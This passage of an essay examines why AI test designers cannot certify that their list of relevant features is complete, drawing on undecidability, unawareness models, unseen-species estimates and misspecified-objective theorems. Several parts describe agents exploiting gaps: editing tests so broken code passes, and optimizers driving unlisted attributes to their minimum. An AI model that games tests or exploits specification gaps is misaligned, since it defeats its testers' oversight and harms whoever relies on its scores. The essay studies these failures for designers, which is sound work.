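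Roli and colleagues could reply that people chose the goal, as they say about learning systems in general. That may matter for whether the algorithm was creative, but it doesn't help a designer who hadn't listed the electrical effects.

Most published criticism of Kauffman's work addresses other claims. Witt (2014), in *Causality and regularity in a ‘creative world’*, objects to the idea that economic innovations have no causes, but an innovation can have an ordinary cause and still be missing from everyone's list. Van der Merwe, in *Stuart Kauffman’s Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, grants Kauffman's premises and asks what limits the things that could come to exist. Kauffman presumably doesn't think that flying spaghetti monsters could evolve, so something must rule them out, but Van der Merwe finds nothing in the theory that does.

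This second criticism is useful to designers because limits on what is possible also apply to uses nobody has thought of. No use of a screwdriver can violate conservation of energy, for example. Social practices impose limits too. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* stresses that the use of a thing depends on other useful things and on what people do with them. For instance, you can't rent out a fishing spear where nobody fishes.

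### Discoveries and self-descriptions

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt that anyone can list future possibilities. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that we cannot use scientific methods to predict future discoveries. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

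The same reasoning applies to relevant features, because what people can do depends on what they know. Kauffman's *Innovation and The Evolution of the Economic Web* describes a man living in a tiny Tokyo apartment when the iPhone was new. He realized he could copy his books with the phone and sell the originals to make space, then offer the same service to other families for a share of the proceeds. The designer of a bookshop security system in 1990 would have had no reason to list whether customers were carrying phones.

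The security designer's list might have been complete in 1990, so Popper's argument shows only that a complete list may not stay complete. This can matter even in a test that lasts an afternoon. Human knowledge won't change much in that time, but the agent being tested may discover something, or may already know something that the testers don't. The testers can't work out in advance exactly what it will discover, because they would then have made the discovery themselves.

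Another argument relies on designers being part of the world they describe. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss agents that are part of their environment and smaller than it. Such an agent can't store a full description of the world, because the description would have to cover everything in the world, including the agent and the description itself.

A counting argument shows that designers' records can't distinguish every possible state of the world. Suppose the records hold n bits, and the world contains these records plus at least one bit that can vary independently of them. The records can be in 2ⁿ states and the world in at least 2ⁿ⁺¹, so at least two states of the world must correspond to the same records. Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, give a similar proof that a finite observer can represent only part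 of a large environment. They add that the observer can't find out how large the environment is.

These proofs limit how many values designers can track, but not how many features they can name. For example, the phrase "every bit in the machine's memory" names billions of features. Self-description is also possible, since programmers can write programs that print their own source code. More practically, whatever designers build to watch an agent becomes part of its environment. In METR's graphics-chip task, the designers misjudged a relevant feature inside their own scoring system.

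### Lists that are complete but useless

A direct reply to the first premise is that a kitchen is finite. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a kitchen three meters in radius that contains a tonne of matter, the limit is a little under 10⁴⁷ bits. Similarly, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on an infinity of some kind, such as unlimited precision. Those proofs are about models of physical systems, and nobody has shown that the systems themselves are undecidable.

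A complete inventory of the kitchen at one moment therefore probably exists in principle. It would be no use for making tea, because none of its 10⁴⁷ entries would be "the milk has gone off". That fact would follow from the entries, but nobody could work it out. The kitchen is also an open environment, so the inventory would be out of date as soon as somebody brought in the shopping.

Designers can also make a list complete by being vague. "It will rain or it won't" covers every possible afternoon. Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), replying to comments on *Economics for a creative world*, hold that nobody can generally assign probabilities to the possible future events in an economy, but they make an exception for very broad descriptions of those events. Such descriptions have the same problem Savage found with his picnic, since an afternoon without rain can still go badly in countless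 ways.

So the first premise is probably false if taken literally. A more plausible version is that no finite inventory of an open environment is both complete and detailed enough for designers to use. Popper's argument and the screwdriver examples make this version believable, at least for environments that last a long time, but neither proves it.

### How far away a cause can be

The second premise, that any feature may be relevant, also seems too strong. Nothing that happens on Saturn during a one-hour test can affect the test, because no effect travels faster than light, and light from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth.

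This rules out nearly the whole universe, but not much on Earth. Light could travel between any two cities in less than a tenth of a second, and computer networks carry some influences almost as fast. Several Terminal-Bench tasks failed because of changes to web pages or software packages that could have been on another continent. If the testers disconnect the network and lock the door, many more features become irrelevant, but everything inside the room could still matter, as could anything that can get through the walls, such as heat, vibration and power cuts. Even a small space can contain many features that are easy to miss. The electrical effects in the robot experiment were inside a chip the researchers had chosen themselves.

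Designers can safely omit some relevant features. Suppose the company that runs the test loses money whenever it rains. Rain is then relevant because it makes every outcome worse, but it does so by the same amount whatever the agent does, so it never affects which action is best. There may be any number of features like this.

Locality therefore weakens the second premise but does not give designers a short list of relevant features. It works best where people have deliberately built barriers, as in McIlraith's controlled industrial environments, and it depends on how well those barriers work.

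### Guarantees that need no list

The third premise is that designers can rule out a feature only by considering it. This is false, because they can often rule out a whole class of cases at once.

Suppose the testers give an agent $50 and send all its payments through a small program. The program keeps track of the amount spent, s, and the balance, b. It refuses any payment p that is larger than b. Otherwise, it adds p to s and subtracts p from b. At the start, s is 0 and b is 50, so:

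s + b = 50 and b ≥ 0

An approved payment doesn't change the total, because (s + p) + (b − p) = s + b. It can't make the balance negative either, because p ≤ b. Both statements are therefore still true after any number of payments, so s can never be more than 50. In computer science, an *invariant* is a statement that every step preserves.

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent buys, who sells it or why the agent wants it, so the testers don't need a list of possible purchases. The limit would still hold if the agent paid a stranger to photograph a whiteboard in another building, which none of the testers had imagined.

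But the proof is about the program as the testers described it, and the real system may be different. If two copies of the program run at the same time, both could read a balance of $50 before either subtracts anything, and the agent could spend $100. The browser might have a saved credit card that lets the agent pay without going through the program. The agent might persuade a person to pay. A hardware fault might change the stored balance. Likewise, a proof about the evolved robot circuits that considered only the transistors and their connections would have missed the electrical effects that made the circuits work.

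To rule these out, the testers would need to list every way the real system could differ from the one in the proof, and that list might also be incomplete. They could extend the proof to cover simultaneous payments, and then hardware faults, but each extension would require new assumptions about whatever the proof still left out.

An invariant also protects only what somebody decided to protect. The agent could stay well within its budget and still spend $3 on something that causes $1 million in damage. The testers have replaced a list of relevant features with a list of guarantees. This helps because a few guarantees can cover a huge number of features, but nothing ensures that the list of guarantees is complete.

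Nobody disputes the fourth premise, that designers have finite time, but if Kauffman is right, more time wouldn't help. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* argues that nobody can meaningfully list the opportunities in an economy, let alone search and compare them, whereas theories of bounded rationality usually attribute the difficulty to the effort required. Roli and colleagues take a more moderate view of models. They think a model can always be extended to cover a behavior it has missed, but that this process never ends. They compare it to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and add that mathematicians very rarely run into such truths in practice. If the comparison holds, designers might never finish their list, but the missing features might cause them little trouble.

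### A sandbox with complete source code

The argument ought to fail for a purely digital sandbox, because its code is a finite and complete description. Roli and colleagues say that an AI agent there has nothing to discover outside the code. One of their examples is Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms evolve, and some became predators or parasites of others. Roli and colleagues don't count this as true novelty, because the starting rules already allowed it, but they accept that such results may completely surprise an observer.

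A complete specification gives designers every rule of the environment but not everything that follows from those rules, so they can still be surprised. Mathematicians have proved that no general method could work out all the consequences.

Rice's theorem, which Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. The practical conclusion, according to the programming newsletter Computer Things, is that there can be no perfect bug finders.

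Suppose a checker could read any program and tell whether it would ever print a certain password. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any given program finishes, which is known as the *halting problem*.

No procedure can solve the halting problem for every program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. If one could, it could be used to write a program that reads another program's text and predicts whether that program would finish when given its own text. The new program would then do the opposite, running forever if the prediction is yes and stopping if it is no. Its prediction would be wrong when it was given its own text, so no such procedure can exist.

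The same argument applies to relevance. Suppose a simulated world has a single setting, which is on or off, and the agent's score starts at zero. The code runs P in the background. If P ever finishes, the agent gets ten points when the setting is on and none when it is off. The setting is therefore relevant exactly when P finishes. No general procedure can identify the relevant features of every simulated world from its code, because it would also have to determine whether any given P finishes. The designers can list this world's only feature, but they may be unable to tell whether it is relevant.

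Dietrich and Fields claim that the frame problem in an open environment is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Part of their proof seems mistaken. They argue that because the halting problem is unsolvable, an agent can't tell whether its next state will be its last, even with complete information about the present. But the halting problem is about whether a program will *ever* finish. Anyone with the complete program and its current state can find out whether it stops at the next step by carrying out that step.

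Their second argument, which uses Rice's theorem, is more convincing. Even if some programs correctly work out everything an action changes in an open environment, no general procedure could decide whether a given program is one of them. The argument doesn't rule out a correct program.

Designers may not need a universal test, because they want to know about one sandbox, not all possible programs. For example, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving the $50 limit, which is a fact about one short program. Designers can also keep a sandbox simple to make it easier to analyze.

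The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Wolfram Science's *Examples of undecidability* notes that questions about regular languages, the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognize, are always decidable. A machine with finite memory and no outside input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Running the machine until it either stops or repeats a state therefore settles whether it will ever stop.

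The microworld with four blocks has sixteen yes-or-no features, which have at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. But a machine with a million two-state parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, which Wikiwand's *Halting problem* describes as a 1 followed by about 300,000 zeroes. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a phone.

Short tests don't avoid the problem either. If an agent can choose among 100 commands at each of 50 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Testers could run any one of them to see what it does, but they could never run more than a tiny fraction.

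### Three conclusions of different strength

"Designers can't list everything relevant" could mean that no complete list exists, that one exists but nobody can produce it, or that somebody might produce one but couldn't confirm that it was complete.

The arguments give little support to the claim that no complete list exists. A list of every bit in a digital sandbox is complete, and a finite kitchen probably has a complete inventory too. To show that an open environment has no complete list, someone would have to prove either that its relevant features are endless and no single description covers them all, or that some possibilities don't yet exist to be listed. Kauffman believes something like the second, but the screwdriver argument doesn't prove it.

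There is a better case that nobody can produce a complete list in a form designers could use. Popper's argument supports this for any environment in which people or agents will make important discoveries, and the number of possible states supports it for large digital environments. Neither argument applies to every task. Somebody may already have written a complete list of what matters for making a cup of tea in a particular kitchen on a particular afternoon.

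That person still couldn't certify that the list is complete, which is the conclusion the arguments support best. Certification would mean ruling out any other relevant feature, including those in parts of the environment that nobody has observed. A general guarantee can rule out some of them, but only if the real kitchen matches its assumptions, and checking that raises the same difficulty. In a closed environment as small as the four-block microworld, designers can certify the list by checking every case. In a larger digital sandbox, they can prove particular facts about the code, but the proofs don't cover the machine that runs it.

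## Reasoning about features nobody has listed

Designers who can't certify that their list is complete may still be able to estimate how often they will meet something that isn't on it, much as the agency with the village wells could estimate that one new well in five would cause unforeseen problems. This is difficult partly because standard models of uncertainty can't represent a possibility that the user has never thought of.

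### Why a standard model leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually describe uncertainty with a *state space*, a set of states that each settle every question in the model. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which it rains. A person knows an event has happened if it happens in every state they consider possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that such models can represent unawareness only in trivial ways.

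One of their examples is someone who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the planned driveway. The proof assumes three things about such a person:

- If they are unaware of the regulation, they don't know about it, and they don't know that they don't know.
- They can never know that they are unaware of this particular regulation.
- If they are unaware of the regulation, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

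Most models also assume that people know whatever is true in every state, which means nobody is ever unaware of anything. Another common assumption is that people who know one thing also know everything that follows from it. Under that assumption, anyone who is unaware of something knows nothing.

To prove this, let U be the statement "the owner is unaware of the regulation", and suppose that U is true. The owner is then unaware of U as well, and so doesn't know that they don't know U. But the owner can never know U, so "the owner doesn't know U" is true in every state. So the owner doesn't know something that is true in every state, which contradicts the assumption that people know all such truths. If we assume instead that people know everything that follows from what they know, the owner can't know anything, because a statement that is always true follows from every statement, and the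 owner doesn't know this one.

Weakening these assumptions doesn't help much. Suppose people know only the obvious truths about things they are aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains". Dekel and colleagues prove that anyone who is unaware of one thing must still be unaware of everything.

Some economists hoped to model unawareness by letting people miss inferences. In one example, a dog barks if a human intrudes, and a cat howls if a dog intrudes. On a quiet night, Sherlock Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson doesn't. Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But if we define unawareness as a complete lack of such knowledge, Watson is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

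The problem arises because each state serves both as the modeler's description of the world and as the person's own. Dekel and colleagues sketch a solution that adds subjective states in which a statement about the regulation is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid the theorem with a more general model. It contains several state spaces, and the poorer ones leave out whatever a person has no concept of. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), however, distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may be adequate for two of them.

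Models with several state spaces are useful to someone who already has the richer description, such as an auditor explaining what a team of testers missed. The testers can't write that description until they have thought of what is in it.

Designers also cannot represent an omitted feature by giving it a probability of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet everything they own on that, whereas someone unaware of the event has no opinion on the bet.

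### "Something else"

People can know that there are things they are unaware of without knowing what those things are. A model can represent such things with a *catch-all*, a single entry that stands for "something not on this list". A catch-all partly answers McCarthy's point that nobody starts with a sample space that includes sea monsters, because it includes them without naming them.

Savage defended the idea in a 1962 discussion, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. The statistician George Barnard had objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, which he thought it never could be. Savage replied that anybody can complete a list by adding "something else". His example was measuring the melting point of californium, a radioactive element. Someone trying to measure it takes for granted that there is a melting point, but californium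 might turn straight into a gas, or behave like glass.

Barnard then asked how likely a penny is to come up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. This is a serious weakness, because Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires that number. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, so it depends partly on how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

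*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives an example of how much this can matter. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for a careless kitchen and 0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001 for a careful one.

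Suppose the inspector started by giving the catch-all 1% and dividing the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. What she should believe now depends almost entirely on a number she doesn't have:

| Chance of five positive tests if "something else" is true | Careless kitchen | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 6% |
| Certain | 1.6% | 98.4% |

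In every row, a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as likely as a careful one. The inspector can therefore compare the hypotheses on her list, even though she can't tell how likely either is overall.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's story, the inspector then realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test positive. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the probability of the catch-all hypothesis indefinite until somebody thinks of a new hypothesis. They then split the new hypothesis off from the catch-all and check how well it predicts the existing evidence, so the inspector doesn't need to order more food. A later paper, *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021), shows that this method loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, and offers a revised method that keeps a version of the guarantee.

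Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the idea of a catch-all is coherent, because "everything else" seems to require some grasp of the full range of possibilities. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can know useful things about a possibility without being able to describe it. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you can't name another kind. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed might expect the current ones to fail too.

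de Canson seems right about how likely the catch-all is to begin with. The agency's one well in five is this sort of evidence. But a record of past surprises doesn't usually tell us how likely a particular test result would be if the explanation were something new, so Barnard's question remains.

### Making room for a discovery

When testers learn that an outcome didn't happen, they remove it and scale up the probabilities of the others, keeping the ratios between them the same. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that people who discover a new possibility should do the opposite. They should scale down the old probabilities to make room for the new one, again keeping the ratios the same. If P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then for any two of the old outcomes A and B:

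P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the testers of the age-checking program have considered three outcomes and then realize that the agent might crash the machine. They assign this a probability of 20%.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fixes the bug | 60% | 48% |
| Agent submits a wrong fix | 30% | 24% |
| Agent runs out of time | 10% | 8% |
| Agent crashes the machine | not considered | 20% |

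The three original outcomes are still in the ratio 6:3:1. The rule doesn't determine the 20%, so the testers have to get that figure from somewhere else. If they had already reserved 20% for a catch-all, they could take the new outcome's share from that and leave the other probabilities unchanged.

The approach also covers new links between familiar things. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but assigned no probability to a connection between them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out old possibilities.

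Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows the rule can't be right in general. Suppose you are staying with Bob, a tenant whose landlord lives in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, say at 40% each, and give the other tenant 20%. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 50% to 60%.

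Suppose you are about to see a fair British ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This is no reason to think that tails is more likely, so your probability for heads should stay at 50%, and some of the probability you gave the lion should move to Stonehenge.

The two cases start with the same probabilities. "Bob" and "a tenant" each have 50%, as do "lion" and "tails". If the ratios between all of these had to stay fixed, the new possibility would get zero probability in either case. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule could solve this, because the landlord should stay as probable as Bob, while heads should stay as probable as tails, not as the lion.

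In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies with a two-stage account in which people first revise their set of possibilities, which includes working out how the old ones correspond to the new ones, and only then extend their probabilities. On this account, Stonehenge divides an existing possibility, tails, while the other tenant adds a new suspect. This seems to give the right answers, but people have to use their knowledge of coins and flats, rather than their old probabilities, to tell which case is which.

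Steele and Stefánsson raise the different problem that a discovery can itself be evidence. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the pair might be planning a surprise party. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. Defenders of the rule could treat this as a discovery that preserves the ratios, followed by a separate learning step. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, since nothing new happens at the second step.

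Testers are likely to face the same problem. They might discover, for example, that the agent can edit the tests so that a broken program passes. Some of the runs they expected to be genuine fixes may instead be runs in which the agent edited the tests. They should therefore lower the probability of a genuine fix, but they have no reason to change the probability of running out of time. Keeping the old ratios between probabilities would be a mistake for unlisted routes in general.

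### The chance of a new kind of surprise

None of this determines how likely a discovery is. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a person's beliefs about the chance of discovering something unknown. The person's choices reveal these beliefs, but the beliefs may be wrong. Statisticians can estimate the chance itself from data.

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the kinds of event that nobody has yet observed. I. J. Good, who also took part in the discussion between Savage and Barnard, published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, N₁, divided by the number of trials, n:

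missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

To see why this works, suppose that each run produces one kind of result, and that kind i has probability pᵢ on every run, whatever happened on the others. The chance that kind i doesn't appear in n runs is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that kind i appears exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because it can appear on any of the n runs and must be absent from all the others. Adding this up over all the kinds gives the expected value of N₁. Dividing by n then gives:

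Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 runs, which is nearly the same as after n runs if n is large. The derivation doesn't require knowing how many kinds there are or what the unseen ones might be.

Suppose testers do 10,000 runs and see 30 kinds of surprise exactly once each. The estimate is 30/10,000, so each new run has about a 0.3% chance of producing a kind of surprise they didn't see in those runs. Because the estimate is based on only 30 surprises, anything from about 0.2% to 0.4% is plausible. If conditions don't change, about 3,000 of the next million runs will produce a kind of surprise that was absent from the first 10,000.

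In practice, the figure depends on how finely the testers divide surprises into kinds and on whether they notice the surprises. They can easily miss a success that came by an unlisted route.

The missing mass differs from the model gap because it doesn't include how much harm each surprise does. But testers can sometimes combine it with a guarantee to limit expected spending. If the payment program stops the agent from spending more than $50 in a run, unseen kinds of surprise can cost at most 0.3% × $50 = 15 cents per run in spending, on average. This figure doesn't include any damage that results.

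### How many kinds are still unseen?

Testers can learn much less from the same data about the number of unseen kinds. Suppose two environments each have a 0.3% chance of a surprise on every run. One has 3,000 possible kinds, each with a probability of one in a million, and the other has 3 million, each with a probability of one in a billion. In either environment, testers should expect about 30 surprises in 10,000 runs and will probably see no kind twice. They would have no way to tell which environment they were in, although one has a thousand times as many unseen kinds.

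It is easier to predict how many new kinds will turn up in a further sample of limited size. Good and George Toulmin published a method in 1956. Let N₂ be the number of kinds seen exactly twice, N₃ the number seen three times, and so on. For a further sample t times as large as the first, the predicted number of new kinds is:

N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

If 30 kinds appeared once, four appeared twice and one appeared three times, a second sample of the same size should contain about 30 − 4 + 1 = 27 new kinds. For a second sample ten times as large as the first, the formula gives 300 − 400 + 1,000 = 900. This is absurd, because the 30 kinds seen once suggest that only about 300 observations in the larger sample would be of new kinds, even counting repeats. The formula multiplies the number of kinds seen three times by 1,000, so a small chance difference in that number changes the estimate enormously.

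Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Optimal prediction of the number of unseen species*, control this by giving less weight to the later terms. They prove that their method works for a further sample up to about log n times the size of the first, where n is the size of the first sample, and that no method can reliably go much further for every possible distribution. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9, so the testers might predict the number of new kinds in roughly the next 90,000 runs, but a million runs would be well beyond the limit. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how the limit grows with n.

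The two imaginary environments show what goes wrong. In the next million runs, testers would find about 1,900 new kinds in the first environment and about 3,000 in the second. Yet in both environments, about 3,000 of those runs would include a surprise absent from the original sample.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If no kind of surprise has appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which would be dangerous to rely on after a small number of runs. When a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians use the *rule of three* to conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is at most about 3/n.

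If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, and it is even lower for higher failure rates. After 10,000 runs without an intrusion, for example, the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 0.03%, which would still allow 300 intrusions in a million runs.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

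The 275 million miles would count as evidence about every cause of fatal crashes, including those nobody had thought of. But the rule applies to a fixed system. If the company changes the software after 200 million miles, it needs some reason to think that the earlier miles are still evidence about the new version.

### Unknown hazards in a safety standard

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken. For example, low sun might stop a working camera from detecting a pedestrian. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them:

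| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the vehicle behaves safely | Test the scenario and reduce the risk |
| Unknown | Learn about these through further testing | Search for these and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Developers can test a vehicle directly in a known hazardous scenario. To find unknown ones, they can use long road tests, simulations with randomly varied conditions, and analysis of each sensor's weaknesses. When they find one, they add it to the known scenarios and try to make it safe. After release, they monitor vehicles for hazards that the tests missed.

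Under ISO 21448, developers set a limit on acceptable risk and choose a testing target that would give good evidence of meeting it. The rule of three is one way to calculate such a target. Developers don't have to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain; in effect, they assume their list of hazards will be incomplete and test whether the missing ones are rare enough.

### When future cases are different

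Good–Turing, the rule of three and test mileage all depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as past ones. If the 10,000 test runs took place in a container without network access, the 0.3% figure applies to further runs in that container and does not cover surprises that only a network connection makes possible.

The estimate can still be useful after a limited change of setting. If no kind of surprise is more than ten times as likely in the new setting as in the old one, the total probability of the unseen kinds is at most ten times as high, or about 3%. But to justify the factor of ten, the testers would need to know how the change affects kinds of surprise they have never seen. If even one harmful kind was impossible in the container and is possible outside it, no finite factor can limit the increase for every kind.

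An agent that searches for unlisted routes can make the assumption false even if the environment stays the same. An agent that issued random commands would almost never find a route that requires one exact sequence of 50 steps, but an agent that understands the commands might take it on the first attempt.

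## What happens when an agent optimizes over an incomplete list

An agent that is good at optimizing will exploit whatever its objective leaves out if doing so improves its score. Suppose a self-driving car's objective includes travel time and collisions but not splashing pedestrians. A car whose speed varied at random would splash someone now and then, but a car that minimizes travel time will drive through every puddle at full speed, even if slowing down would add only a second to the trip.

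The puddle example comes from Saisubramanian and colleagues, who link such side effects to older work on incomplete models. They count the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons an agent's model leaves out relevant details. Splashing is an indirect effect of driving, like the movement of the spoon in the cup. They also mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess further as it covered more of the floor.

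A better model of the world would not by itself prevent this. A car might track every puddle to avoid skidding and still soak people, because its objective doesn't include keeping them dry.

### Trading away what the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with L attributes, which are features that people want more of. The designers give the agent an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so once all the resources are in use, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

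The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) says that if the agent keeps improving its objective and the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. That would improve the objective, so the state wouldn't be final. The theorem requires only that the objective is continuous and always increases with the attributes it includes.

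In their example, a website recommends content, and its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and suppose that none can fall below zero. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5, which brings the sum of squares to 100. But the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, because these are easier to measure. Full optimization then raises those two to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a utility of about 14.1.

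The loss may not be visible at first. Suppose the site starts with a simple ranking that is good for diversity and well-being, with attribute values of (1, 1, 7, 7). Suppose also that the agent changes each pair of attributes together.

| State | Objective (first two attributes) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

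Designers who checked the site at the second state would find that the agent had improved it on every measure they used, and overall. The last step raises the objective by 1% but cuts utility by about 12%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. For any level of utility, however low, optimizing any incomplete objective of the kind described above will eventually push utility to that level or below it if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. This requires that, for each level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. They also prove the converse, that without this condition there is some incomplete objective for which the loss is not guaranteed.

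The condition fails if utility and cost are both simple sums. Each unit taken from one attribute then adds exactly one unit to another, so utility stays the same however uneven the attributes become.

An agent that optimizes over an incomplete list of attributes can lower overall utility if each further increase in an attribute takes more resources than the last. Suppose two attributes, x and y, start at zero and together use eˣ + eʸ units of a resource, of which 2 are available. Utility is x + y. An agent that maximizes only x can't raise it above about 0.69, but it will lower y to its minimum to free resources for x. If that minimum is −10, utility ends at about −9.3, and if it is −1,000, utility ends at about −999.3. If y has no minimum, utility falls without limit as x approaches 0.69.

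Loss is therefore unbounded only if attributes can fall without limit, and many can't. A feed can't become less diverse than one video on repeat. Designers can also set floors themselves, such as the payment program's $50 limit on the agent's spending. The model's other strong assumption is that everything people value competes for the same resources. An agent has no reason to lower an attribute if doing so frees nothing it can use.

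### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could respond by naming more attributes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely optimize it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. In their model, the designers fix the objective in advance, and the agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the best expected score.

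The answer depends on three quantities:

- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome.
- The *safety threshold*, v, is the expected value below which performance counts as catastrophic.
- The *baseline*, q, is the expected value of letting a capable agent optimize an objective that has nothing to do with people's preferences, plus half a standard deviation.

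Marklund and colleagues expect the baseline to be close to zero, because a capable agent with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world in arbitrary ways. An agent that knows nothing does much less damage. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over. The threshold lies between these two levels of performance.

Their theorem is that an objective that keeps performance at or above the threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

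(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor of 1/p is needed because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to attain. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, they must list about a million safe outcomes to expect the agent to be able to attain one.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the part in brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. The objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes) if attainability is one in a million, and at least 2.3 trillion bits (290 gigabytes) if it is one in a trillion.

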